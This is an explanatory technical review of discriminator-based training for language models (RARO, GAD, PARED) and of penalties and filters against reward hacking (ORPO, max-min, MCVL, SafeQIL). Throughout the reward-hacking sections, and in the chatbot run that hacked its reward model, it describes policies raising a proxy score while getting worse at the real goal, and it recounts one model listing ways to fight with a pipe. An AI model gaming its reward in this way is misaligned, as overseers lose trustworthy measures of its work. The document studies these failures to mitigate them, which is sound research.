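Demonstrations often contain an expert's answer without the reasoning behind it. Cloning such answers with a model that reasons first would require adding up the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to the answer, which is impractical. A discriminator avoids this because it needs only the finished answer. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a discriminator to train reasoning models with a method called RARO.

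RARO trains one language model to act as both policy and discriminator. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The discriminator, which Cai and colleagues call a critic, sees the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer, then reasons about which answer is the expert's and picks one or declares a tie. On the maths tasks, the discriminator gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy gets 1 if the discriminator picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Each reinforcement learning step trains both roles together by updating their shared weights.

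With these rewards, picking an answer gives the discriminator a higher expected reward than declaring a tie only if its pick is more than 55% likely to be correct. Without the tie option, it would have to guess whenever the policy's answer was as good as the expert's, and the policy's reward would be noise. In practice, it eventually declared a tie on about 70% of pairs.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 provided the expert answers. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. For the poetry task, they took about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the policy's poem was better than the original. The table gives percentages for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other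 two tasks.

| Training | Countdown, correct | DeepMath, correct | Poetry, wins against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning with model-written explanations | 12.5 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert answer | 2.2 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
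| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | n/a |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here the expert's answer was always the preferred one.

RARO beat every other method that had no answer checker. On DeepMath, it achieved about 60% of the gain possible with a checker. Much of its lead over cloning on Countdown seems to come from reasoning at length. The cloned model got 40.7% right however many tokens it was allowed, while RARO got 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512 and 61.3% with 4,096.

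The method is fairly sensitive to changes in its design. With the smallest model on DeepMath, RARO scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for plain fine-tuning. Half of the pairs that the discriminator trains on come from a store of the policy's earlier answers. Removing this store cut the score to 35.4%, and the policy cycled through a few tricks that the discriminator no longer detected. Removing the discriminator's reasoning gave 35.9%, because the discriminator then called every pair a tie. Judging answers one at a time gave 36.9%, and removing the tie option gave 38.6%. Using separate models for the policy and the discriminator gave 39.4%, but each score has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so this last difference could be chance. On poetry, the rewards kept oscillating even with the full method.

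### Copying a teacher known only through its text

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Companies that sell access to a model usually provide its text but not its token probabilities, so the standard method is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues added a discriminator and called the result generative adversarial distillation (GAD).

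The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The discriminator started as a copy of the student that output a single score. It trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss −log σ(score of teacher's answer − score of student's answer), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. After one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning, the student wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator scored them. The GRPO algorithm then raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their prompt.

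*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ideal score under this loss is the familiar log density ratio, log(p_teacher / p_student), plus a constant for each prompt. The constant makes no difference because GRPO compares answers only within a group, and all answers in a group share a prompt.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the comparison with plain fine-tuning, using three other language models as judges. In both papers, the judge scores the student's answer and a reference answer out of ten each. The reported score is the student's percentage of the total, so 50 means the two scored equally. The table shows averages over four sets of test prompts. Its first row comes from Ye and colleagues, and the others come from Ma and colleagues.

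| Judge | Qwen 7B, fine-tuned | Qwen 7B, GAD | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Llama 8B, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 50.2 | 48.7 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.0 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 41.4 | 43.1 |

GAD leads in every row, but the margin ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points. The scale compresses differences. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a rise from 49 to 50 means the model's own answer scored about 0.3 points higher out of 10. Human annotators also preferred GAD. In nearly every match-up that Ye and colleagues ran, it won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30%.

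Ma and colleagues then filled half of each discriminator batch with pairs from recent training steps, much as RARO does with its store of old answers. This raised the averages by a further 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD.

The students are still easy to tell apart from the teacher. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, the GAD discriminator picked out the teacher's answer 89% of the time on average. The students improved by becoming more like the teacher and didn't need to match it.

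Part of the difficulty may come from the discriminator's loss. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, observe that the discriminator learns to separate teacher from student, whereas GRPO needs it to rank the student's answers. Suppose the teacher's answer scores 2 and two student answers both score 0. The average loss is 0.13. If the student answers score 1 and −1 instead, the loss rises to 0.18, although the student can learn which answer to prefer only when the scores differ. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. In a GAD run, the spread of scores within a group was less than 15% of the overall spread in about 8.5% of groups. Adding a loss term that favours well-spaced scores kept that figure below 2%.

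### Correctness, style or length?

RARO's discriminator probably rewards correctness on the maths tasks, but largely because of how Cai and colleagues set it up. They prompt it to pick the correct answer of two, rather than the one an expert wrote. The answers are also short expressions or numbers, which leave little room for differences in style. None of the five ablations changes the prompt's wording, so they can't show whether a discriminator with a neutral prompt would have learned to check the maths. The criteria for poetry are even less clear. Cai and colleagues say that the discriminator may prefer vastly different answers at different points in training.

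In open-ended chat, a discriminator can easily use style and length as shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can tell which of two models wrote an answer from style features alone. Length also distinguishes some pairs of models, but not all.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, students trained with GAD wrote longer answers than their teacher. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged 329 tokens per answer on the main test prompts. Qwen 7B averaged 345 before distillation, 320 after plain fine-tuning and 414 after GAD. The 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 after GAD, a third more than the teacher. A student that matched the reference distribution would have matched its length too. GPT-4o scored the answers under instructions to consider their level of detail, so some of GAD's extra points may have come from length. The 14-billion-parameter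 student outscored its teacher by 52.1 to 51.7, which is hard to explain by resemblance alone. Without a comparison at equal length, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better content.

Freezing the discriminator makes the problem much worse. When Ye and colleagues trained a student against a fixed discriminator, the student's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens after about 300 steps. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) explains that a discriminator trained only against the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the expert's. The paper's system, PARED, therefore keeps retraining the discriminator. Once the policy's answers are longer than the expert's, a retrained discriminator can treat length as a sign that the policy wrote the answer, which removes the reward for padding.

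PARED also comes closest to separating the possible rewards, because its discriminator receives only eight numbers about each answer: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the shares of several topics, and length. Wiliński and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or for children. Another model compared each trained version's answers with the original model's. Fine-tuning alone won 79.0% of the decided comparisons, fine-tuning followed by PARED won 85.8%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on just the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings won 73.8%.

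Matching the expert's profile worked better than maximizing the two quality ratings. A likely reason is that the discriminator stops rewarding a feature once the policy has as much of it as the expert does, while a plain rating keeps rewarding increases.

### Training without a separate adversary

Alternating updates between the policy and a discriminator takes a lot of compute, and training can fail if the two models are badly matched. When Ye and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, GAD scored 49.0 on the main test set, just below plain fine-tuning at 49.2. Sun and van der Schaar, as well as Xiao and colleagues, cite instability and heavy compute use as reasons to avoid the adversarial loop.

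Sun and van der Schaar train a discriminator once, with the fine-tuned model's answers as positive examples and the original model's as negative ones. If the positive examples were expert answers instead, the discriminator may learn only to recognize that a different author wrote them. Answers from two versions of the same model are more alike, so the remaining differences are more likely to be what fine-tuning improved.

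Xiao and colleagues remove the separate discriminator altogether. If π_old is the policy that wrote the practice answers, the ideal log-odds are log(p_ref / π_old). A perfectly trained policy π would equal p_ref, so its own log(π / π_old) would be the same number. They therefore define

f = β × log(π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) + γ,

with constants β and γ, and use f as the log-odds in an ordinary two-class loss on expert answers and answers from π_old. Training this classifier trains the policy directly, with no reinforcement learning.

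*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simplifies GAD further. The method collects one answer per prompt from the original student, fine-tunes the student briefly on the teacher's answers, then runs DPO with the teacher's answer preferred to the student's. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. For a 7-billion-parameter student, training took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory per chip. Chen and colleagues took GAD's scores from the original paper instead of rerunning it, so a lead this small may not mean much, but the saving in time is convincing.

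Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the student's answers with fresh ones partway through training. This lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter student from 49.2 to 48.5 or less. They think the newer answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. They expect the same problem with large students, whose first answers may already be comparable to the teacher's.

The case for a separate adversary is weak for chat but stronger for reasoning. Iterative DPO uses much the same kind of pairs as SODA, yet in Cai and colleagues' tests it made the 7-billion-parameter model worse at maths, while RARO improved it by 13 points.

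### Harmful output

The studies of RARO, GAD and GAD's successors mostly measured answer quality. Cai and colleagues counted correct solutions and winning poems. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and Ma and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used similar overall scores. None of these measures would show whether a student had become more willing to give dangerous instructions.

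Sun and van der Schaar tested on both the harmless and the helpful parts of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and Xiao and colleagues included a safety test alongside maths and coding. But both groups used methods designed to avoid adversarial training.

PARED comes closest to testing an adversarially trained model on safety and helpfulness together. Its discriminator receives harmlessness as one of its features, and its prompts come from the same Anthropic dataset, but the main result is an overall win rate that doesn't separate safety from helpfulness. Wiliński and colleagues give an example in which a child asks how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal as one. The original model ended up listing ways to fight with the pipe. PARED's model refused and suggested exercise, writing and talking to a trusted adult, but the model with plain fine-tuning also refused.

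## Can a discriminator stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward?

A policy trained only to imitate is not rewarded for outperforming its demonstrator. To do better, it needs a reward for the task itself, but designers can rarely specify everything they want, so they use a proxy reward. Optimising the proxy can lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score while getting worse at what the designers actually want. A discriminator can counter this by penalising the policy for behaving unlike a base policy. This has worked well in several simulations, but it depends on a suitable penalty strength and a base policy that is already fairly good.

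In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars share a motorway junction with human drivers. The designers want short commutes, and they use the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed alone parks a car on the on-ramp permanently. Traffic on the motorway then moves fast because nobody merges, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

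### What counts as a proxy, and as hacking it

A definition of reward hacking has to exclude rewards that were never sensible. Training a policy on the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but nobody would call that hacking. The definition also needs a threshold for how poor the results must be, because a policy with mediocre results has not necessarily hacked its reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the base policy for both purposes. Let P be the proxy reward and R the true reward for a situation and action. P is a correlated proxy if

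r = E_base[ (P − mean of P)/σ_P × (R − mean of R)/σ_R ]

is greater than zero. The means and the standard deviations σ_P and σ_R all describe the base policy's own behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for P gets less true reward than the base policy does.

The definition allows the proxy to be very wrong about behaviour the base policy never shows, such as parking on a ramp forever. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy accepted only rescaled copies of the true reward, so hardly any real proxy would meet it. Learned rewards can also meet the newer definition. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

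Under this definition, though, a policy that exploits the proxy does not count as hacking the reward if it still slightly outperforms a weak base policy, such as a bad driver.

### A lower bound on the true gain

Suppose the new policy raises the average proxy reward by g, in units of σ_P, and its occupancy measure has chi-squared divergence χ² from the base policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in units of σ_R,

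true gain ≥ (1/r) × (g − √(1 − r²) × √χ²).

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, P − rR, then has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base policy to the new one can raise the average of this part by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ². This increase equals g − r × (true gain), so rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

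With a correlation of 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If the proxy gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 1.25 × (2 − 0.6 × 2) = 1.0. If the policy achieves the same proxy gain by moving further from the reference distribution, with χ² = 16, the bound is 1.25 × (2 − 0.6 × 4) = −0.5. The true reward might still have risen, but the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

The bound requires that the policy never does anything the base policy never does, because otherwise the chi-squared divergence is infinite. It therefore can't guarantee any improvement that depends on new behaviour. The bound also applies to average reward, so it provides little assurance against a rare disaster, although a cap on the density ratio would limit how much more often the policy could cause one than the base policy does.

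To apply the theorem, designers can train the policy to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²). A better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Copying the base policy gives a bound of zero, so a policy that actually reaches the maximum of this objective can't do worse than the base policy, but it may not do better. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy gets a bound above zero.

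### Why similar actions can lead to different situations

Chatbot training usually penalises the KL divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the base policy's, averaged over the situations the new policy reaches. This penalty is easy to compute when the base policy is a program, and it needs no discriminator. But it can stay small even when the new policy ends up in very different situations from the base policy.

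In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy controls insulin doses, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this proxy learns to give slightly less insulin than the base policy. Each dose looks normal, but the small reductions add up over time, and the patient's glucose goes far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions barely increases, whereas a penalty on the occupancy measure increases clearly because the patient is now in a state the base policy rarely allows.

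Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the policy can leave a good situation but never return to it, and the proxy reward is wrongly higher after it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy leaves with probability 1% at each step and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between those choices is only about 0.004 nats, but the new policy spends a third less time in the good situation. As the discount factor approaches 1, the difference in actions approaches zero, while the lost time stays at about a third.

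For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, comparing answers is the same as comparing occupancy measures, because the policy has no influence over which prompt arrives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ as language models hold longer conversations and use tools.

### How ORPO works

Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) uses much the same loop as GAIL, with two differences. It collects new reference samples in every round by running the base policy, and it trains the learned policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on the discriminator's output.

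The discriminator outputs a number d for each situation and action, and its training minimises

E_policy[log(1 + e^(−d))] + E_base[log(1 + e^d)].

Here e^d estimates the density ratio μ_policy / μ_base, and the average of e^d − 1 over the policy's samples estimates χ². The adjusted reward is

P − (λ/√χ²) × e^d.

At the pedestrian crossing, where χ² was 40.2, this penalty is 0.09λ for slowing down, 0.48λ for holding speed and 31.5λ for speeding up. ORPO can also use KL divergence, which makes the penalty λ × d. Slowing down then gets a bonus of 0.59λ, and the penalty for speeding up falls to 5.30λ.

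Exponentiating a neural network's output is risky because one overconfident output can dominate all the others. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore cap the penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². Without the cap, numerical errors stopped training. The penalty in the theorem has no cap, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the algorithm they ran.

### Results in five environments

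Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks. In each task, the proxy reward correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy alone led to reward hacking.

| Task | True reward | Proxy | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | Average speed | Clone of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Infection control, including political cost | The same without political cost | Clone of hand-written and real government strategies |
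| Glucose | Patient's health | Mainly the cost of insulin | Clone of an established insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from one with 70 million | Model fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Tomatoes | Number of watered tomatoes | The same, plus a reward for standing in a sprinkler | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The next table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

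| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Situations only, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | n/a | 7.07 |
| Situations only, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| Situations and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
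| Situations and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | n/a | 8.54 |

The glucose results fit the theory best. Without a penalty, the policy scored −599.0, far below the base policy's −72.6. Penalising divergence in actions raised the score to −74.8, which was still no improvement on the base policy. Penalising chi-squared divergence in the full occupancy measure raised it to −47.6, achieving about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

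Chi-squared divergence over situations and actions, the variant best supported by the theory, also performed best on traffic and tomatoes. On the pandemic task, both penalties on situations alone did better. The KL version was the better of the two, but it achieved only about a fifth of the improvement from training on the true reward. Penalising situations alone isn't a safe default either, because on traffic the chi-squared version of this penalty barely beat the base policy and did much worse than the simple penalty on actions.

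The chatbot test is evidence for chi-squared divergence rather than for discriminators, since it computed the action probabilities directly instead of using a discriminator. The median win rates were close, but the KL penalty was less reliable. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the five models trained with chi-squared won 52 to 54% of comparisons against the base policy. The five trained with KL won 12 to 54%, because one run hacked the reward.

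### Choosing the penalty strength

The results table makes all the methods look better than they are, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength using the true reward, and a designer who could measure that reward so easily would have less need for a proxy.

The strength of the penalty matters a lot. On traffic, the policy trained with the favoured penalty scored −1.15 at the best strength and −54.35 at a quarter of that strength, nearly as bad as with no penalty. On glucose, it beat the base policy at only three of the seven strengths tried. Weak penalties allowed hacking, but the policy trained with the strongest penalty also did worse than the base policy, scoring −113.3. According to the theorem, an unnecessarily strong penalty should reduce the improvement without making the policy worse than the base policy. Errors in the discriminator's estimates or in the policy's training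 probably caused the low score.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as unknown and train the policy for the worst case. Their method considers every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. It works out which of these would be worst for the current policy, then improves the policy on that reward. The worst case has an exact formula, which gives a tighter bound:

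true gain ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

With the same correlation of 0.8 and proxy gain of 2, the two bounds compare as follows.

| χ² | Bound of Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound of Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The new bound is much better at χ² = 4 because that is the smallest divergence that can produce a proxy gain of 2. The policy must have moved directly towards behaviour the proxy favours, with no other changes that could lower the true reward in the worst case. But both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, g²/(1 − r²), so the tighter one doesn't certify any additional policies as safe and only gives a better estimate of how much the certified policies gain.

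Liu and colleagues also found that, in practice, ORPO's discriminator gets too few updates per round to estimate the density ratio well, so the policy can still visit situations that the base policy never reaches. In their traffic test, ORPO's policy spent 0.038% of its time in such situations. Training the discriminator for longer cut this to 0.018%, and the new max-min method cut it to zero.

The next table gives the true reward in their own runs. The glucose figures are again in thousands, but the traffic figures are not. The linear version of max-min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the gap between cars.

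| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 15.97 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 16.51 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | n/a | 7.96 |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 16.32 | 8.24 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

ORPO still did best on the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. On the pandemic task it did worse than the base policy, which counts as reward hacking under the definition ORPO was built on. A better-trained discriminator fixed the pandemic result but lowered the scores on the traffic and tomato tasks.

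The max-min method's advantage is in the worst case. On traffic, under the worst plausible reward, ORPO's policy scored about 19,600 standard deviations below the base policy, while the max-min policy scored 268 below. On glucose, the figures were 27.5 and 1.7. These comparisons exclude runs that reach situations the base policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit.

Even so, the base policy would score zero on this measure. Every policy trained with ORPO or the general max-min method has a negative worst case, so none of them is guaranteed to beat the base policy. The optimum of the max-min objective can't be negative, so training fell well short of it.

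The linear version did achieve positive worst-case values, 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic task, because far fewer rewards are plausible once the features are fixed. When Liu and colleagues used the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, these values fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee depends on listing the right features, and bad proxies often result from omitting one. The method still shows designers which features a policy is vulnerable on. In the traffic test, the worst-case reward put most of its weight on the gap between cars.

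Max-min training also needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues chose it using the worst-case score, which does not require the true reward. The results are sensitive to r. On traffic, only two of the nine values they tried (0.3 and 0.4) gave a policy better than the base policy. ORPO beat the base policy at seven of the nine corresponding strengths, although those covered a narrower range. If designers can measure the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, they can estimate r from that sample instead.

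### When the best policy is far from the base policy

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether tuning the penalty strength could work at all in four small grid games. For each game they trained three policies: a safe one that stopped learning early, one that hacked the proxy reward, and a good one that learned from the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty strength would rank the good policy above the other two, with the safe policy as the reference.

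Suppose the safe, good and hacking policies earn proxy rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and each is penalised by λ times its distance from the safe policy, which is 2 for the good policy and 5 for the hacking policy. The good policy scores higher than the safe one only if 14 − 2λ > 10, so λ must be below 2. It scores higher than the hacking policy only if 14 − 2λ > 30 − 5λ, so λ must also be above about 5.3, and no value meets both conditions. If the hacking policy were at distance 12, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work.

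The table shows the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable strength existed. The answer depends partly on how one turns the trained networks into policies. The "soft" policies choose better-rated actions more often than worse-rated ones, and the "near-greedy" policies take the best-rated action except on the 5% of moves that are random.

| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
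|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, square root of chi-squared | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft, KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-greedy, square root of chi-squared | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Near-greedy, KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength worked. The policy is supposed to collect diamonds, but a switch raises the proxy reward for a rock from −1 to +10. A penalty large enough to cancel the gain from this hack also cancels the gain from collecting diamonds better.

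Opryshko and colleagues tested the objective without training ORPO, which might have found a fourth policy modestly better than the safe one. The tomato results of Laidlaw and colleagues look much better partly because their base policy was a nearly ideal policy with some random moves added, so the best policy was close to it. The safe policy in this test had learned in a version of the game without the hack, and transferred imperfectly to the full game.

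Opryshko and colleagues propose MCVL, a method that doesn't tie the policy to a base policy. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, MCVL trains two copies of the policy, one with that experience and one without. It scores both using its current estimate of total reward, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. In four games and three simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

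MCVL needs initial data without any hacking, rather than a good base policy. Without such data, it hacked as much as an ordinary learner. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato, it also needed a model of the game that the bucket didn't affect. If the initial data already reward the wrong thing, MCVL will preserve that mistake.

Designers can also correct the proxy itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that penalties require a high-performing reference policy, which many projects lack. Their method collects human preferences between runs of the proxy-trained policy and runs of a reference policy, then learns a correction to add to the proxy. It favours corrections that lower rewards the proxy had set too high. The reference policy can be mediocre because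 it serves only as a comparison. They report that the method matched or beat the alternatives on a suite of reward-hacking benchmarks and needed substantially fewer preferences to reach good performance.

### Using demonstrations to fill in missing safety rules

Sometimes the reward is right as far as it goes but leaves out safety rules that nobody has written down. A car might have a reward for making progress and recordings of drivers who also obeyed unstated rules about cyclists. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present an algorithm for this case called SafeQIL. Its discriminator estimates the probability I(s) that a situation s belongs to the demonstrated distribution, and the reward at each step is

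I(s) × task reward + (1 − I(s)) × safety penalty.

With a task reward of 1 and a safety penalty of −1, the combined reward is 0.8 when I = 0.9 and −0.8 when I = 0.1. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy therefore loses most of the task reward and also receives a penalty, so a large task reward can't easily outweigh the penalty.

SafeQIL also discourages high reward estimates in unfamiliar situations. Like many reinforcement learning methods, it learns a Q-value for each action, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. When the discriminator classifies a situation as unlike the demonstrations, SafeQIL finds the most similar demonstrated situation and penalises any Q-value higher than the Q-value there. Without this penalty, the policy might cross an unfamiliar area to reach a large estimated reward on the other side.

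Some earlier methods score a whole run by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. Even a run of 100 steps that are each 95% likely to be safe scores only about 0.006. A single bad step can also give the whole run a low score, so the policy gains nothing by recovering. SafeQIL scores each step separately, so a policy that strays can start earning the task reward again by returning to familiar situations.

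Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that no action in an unfamiliar situation can have a higher value than the demonstrated ones, but the proof holds only if the discriminator gives a definite yes or no. If it outputs probabilities, this bound can fail, and SafeQIL enforces it only on average. The penalty also applies to every situation that looks unlike the demonstrations, including safe ones the drivers never happened to visit.

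## How does a discriminator filter actions before they are carried out?

Unlike a penalty during training, a filter leaves the policy unchanged and only determines which of its proposals the car carries out. It can remove most bad proposals if the policy also makes plenty of good ones. But filters tend to block many harmless actions too, and they are less effective when another part of the system picks the highest-scoring action among those that pass.

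### Rejecting by threshold

The simplest rule rejects any action whose D is below a cut-off. At the pedestrian crossing, a cut-off of 0.1 blocks only speeding up. If the policy keeps proposing actions until one passes, it needs 1.25 proposals per action on average. The car then slows down 62.5% of the time and holds its speed 37.5% of the time, whereas the drivers held their speed only 9.9% of the time. The filter removes the worst action but leaves the others in the wrong proportions. A cut-off of 0.3 would also block holding speed, so the car would always slow down.

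No cut-off on the discriminator's score can correct a policy that produces some behaviour too often. As Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, that behaviour should still occur sometimes, and a threshold passes either all of it or none.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling accepts each proposal with a probability that depends on its density ratio. Let M be the largest value of p_ref / p_policy over all actions. The acceptance probability is

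(p_ref / p_policy) / M = e^(ℓ − ℓ_max),

where ℓ is the discriminator's log-odds for the action and ℓ_max is the highest log-odds for any action. At the crossing, slowing down has the largest ratio, 0.90 / 0.50, so M is 1.8.

| Action | Policy | After a cut-off at D = 0.1 | Acceptance probability | After rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, slow down | 0.50 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B, hold speed | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.183 | 0.099 |
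| C, speed up | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0028 | 0.001 |

Of all proposals, 50% are for A and pass, 5.5% are for B and pass, and 0.056% are for C and pass. Dividing each by their total, 55.6%, gives exactly the drivers' probabilities. The policy needs 1.8 proposals per accepted action on average. *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models* (2023) gives the general rule that a fraction 1/M of proposals pass.

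Unequal numbers of policy and reference samples shift the log-odds by a constant. This shift would affect which actions pass a fixed cut-off, but here it cancels in ℓ − ℓ_max.

Rejection sampling exactly reproduces the drivers' distribution of actions, so the car speeds up towards a pedestrian one time in a thousand because they did. A safety engineer may prefer the cruder threshold, which never allows this. Neither rule can supply an action that the policy doesn't propose. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) makes this criticism of accept-or-reject schemes in general, and instead modifies each sample to raise its density ratio.

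Rejection sampling can also be very slow. If a filter judged ten independent crossings as a single run, M would be 1.8^10, and the policy would need about 357 proposed runs for each accepted one. The problem is much worse with images. When Azadi and colleagues estimated M from 10,000 samples, 98.9% of their generated images had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They added a constant to raise the acceptance rate, but the method then no longer guarantees exact recovery.

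On a toy problem with 25 clusters of points, the adjusted method still raised the share of samples that fell close to a cluster from 70% to 90%, without changing the number of clusters covered. On photographs, it raised the Inception Score, which measures how recognisable and varied images are, from 62.4 to 76.1.

### Why a discriminator from the end of training makes a poor filter

After fully successful GAIL training, the discriminator can't usefully filter the policy's actions, because D is 1/2 for all of them. A cut-off passes every action if it is below 1/2 and blocks every action if it is above 1/2. In rejection sampling, M is 1 and every action passes.

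The discriminator does no harm while the policy stays the same, because the policy already matches the reference. But if engineers retrain the policy, perhaps for shorter journeys, the old discriminator may not catch new faults. Its output estimates the density ratio between the drivers' behaviour and the old policy's, so it won't necessarily be low for the new policy's mistakes.

In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator in a large traffic simulator. Its average score stayed near 0.5, which is chance, with little variation as the simulated traffic became steadily more realistic. They used the discriminator only as a training reward, and scores near chance are a good sign for that use.

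Real discriminators usually retain some information, which is why Azadi and colleagues' method could improve the images. Azadi and colleagues suggest that recognising a flaw in a distribution may be easier than producing one without it, and that training may stop too early. But a score near chance doesn't prove that the policy has matched the reference, as the Klask robot showed.

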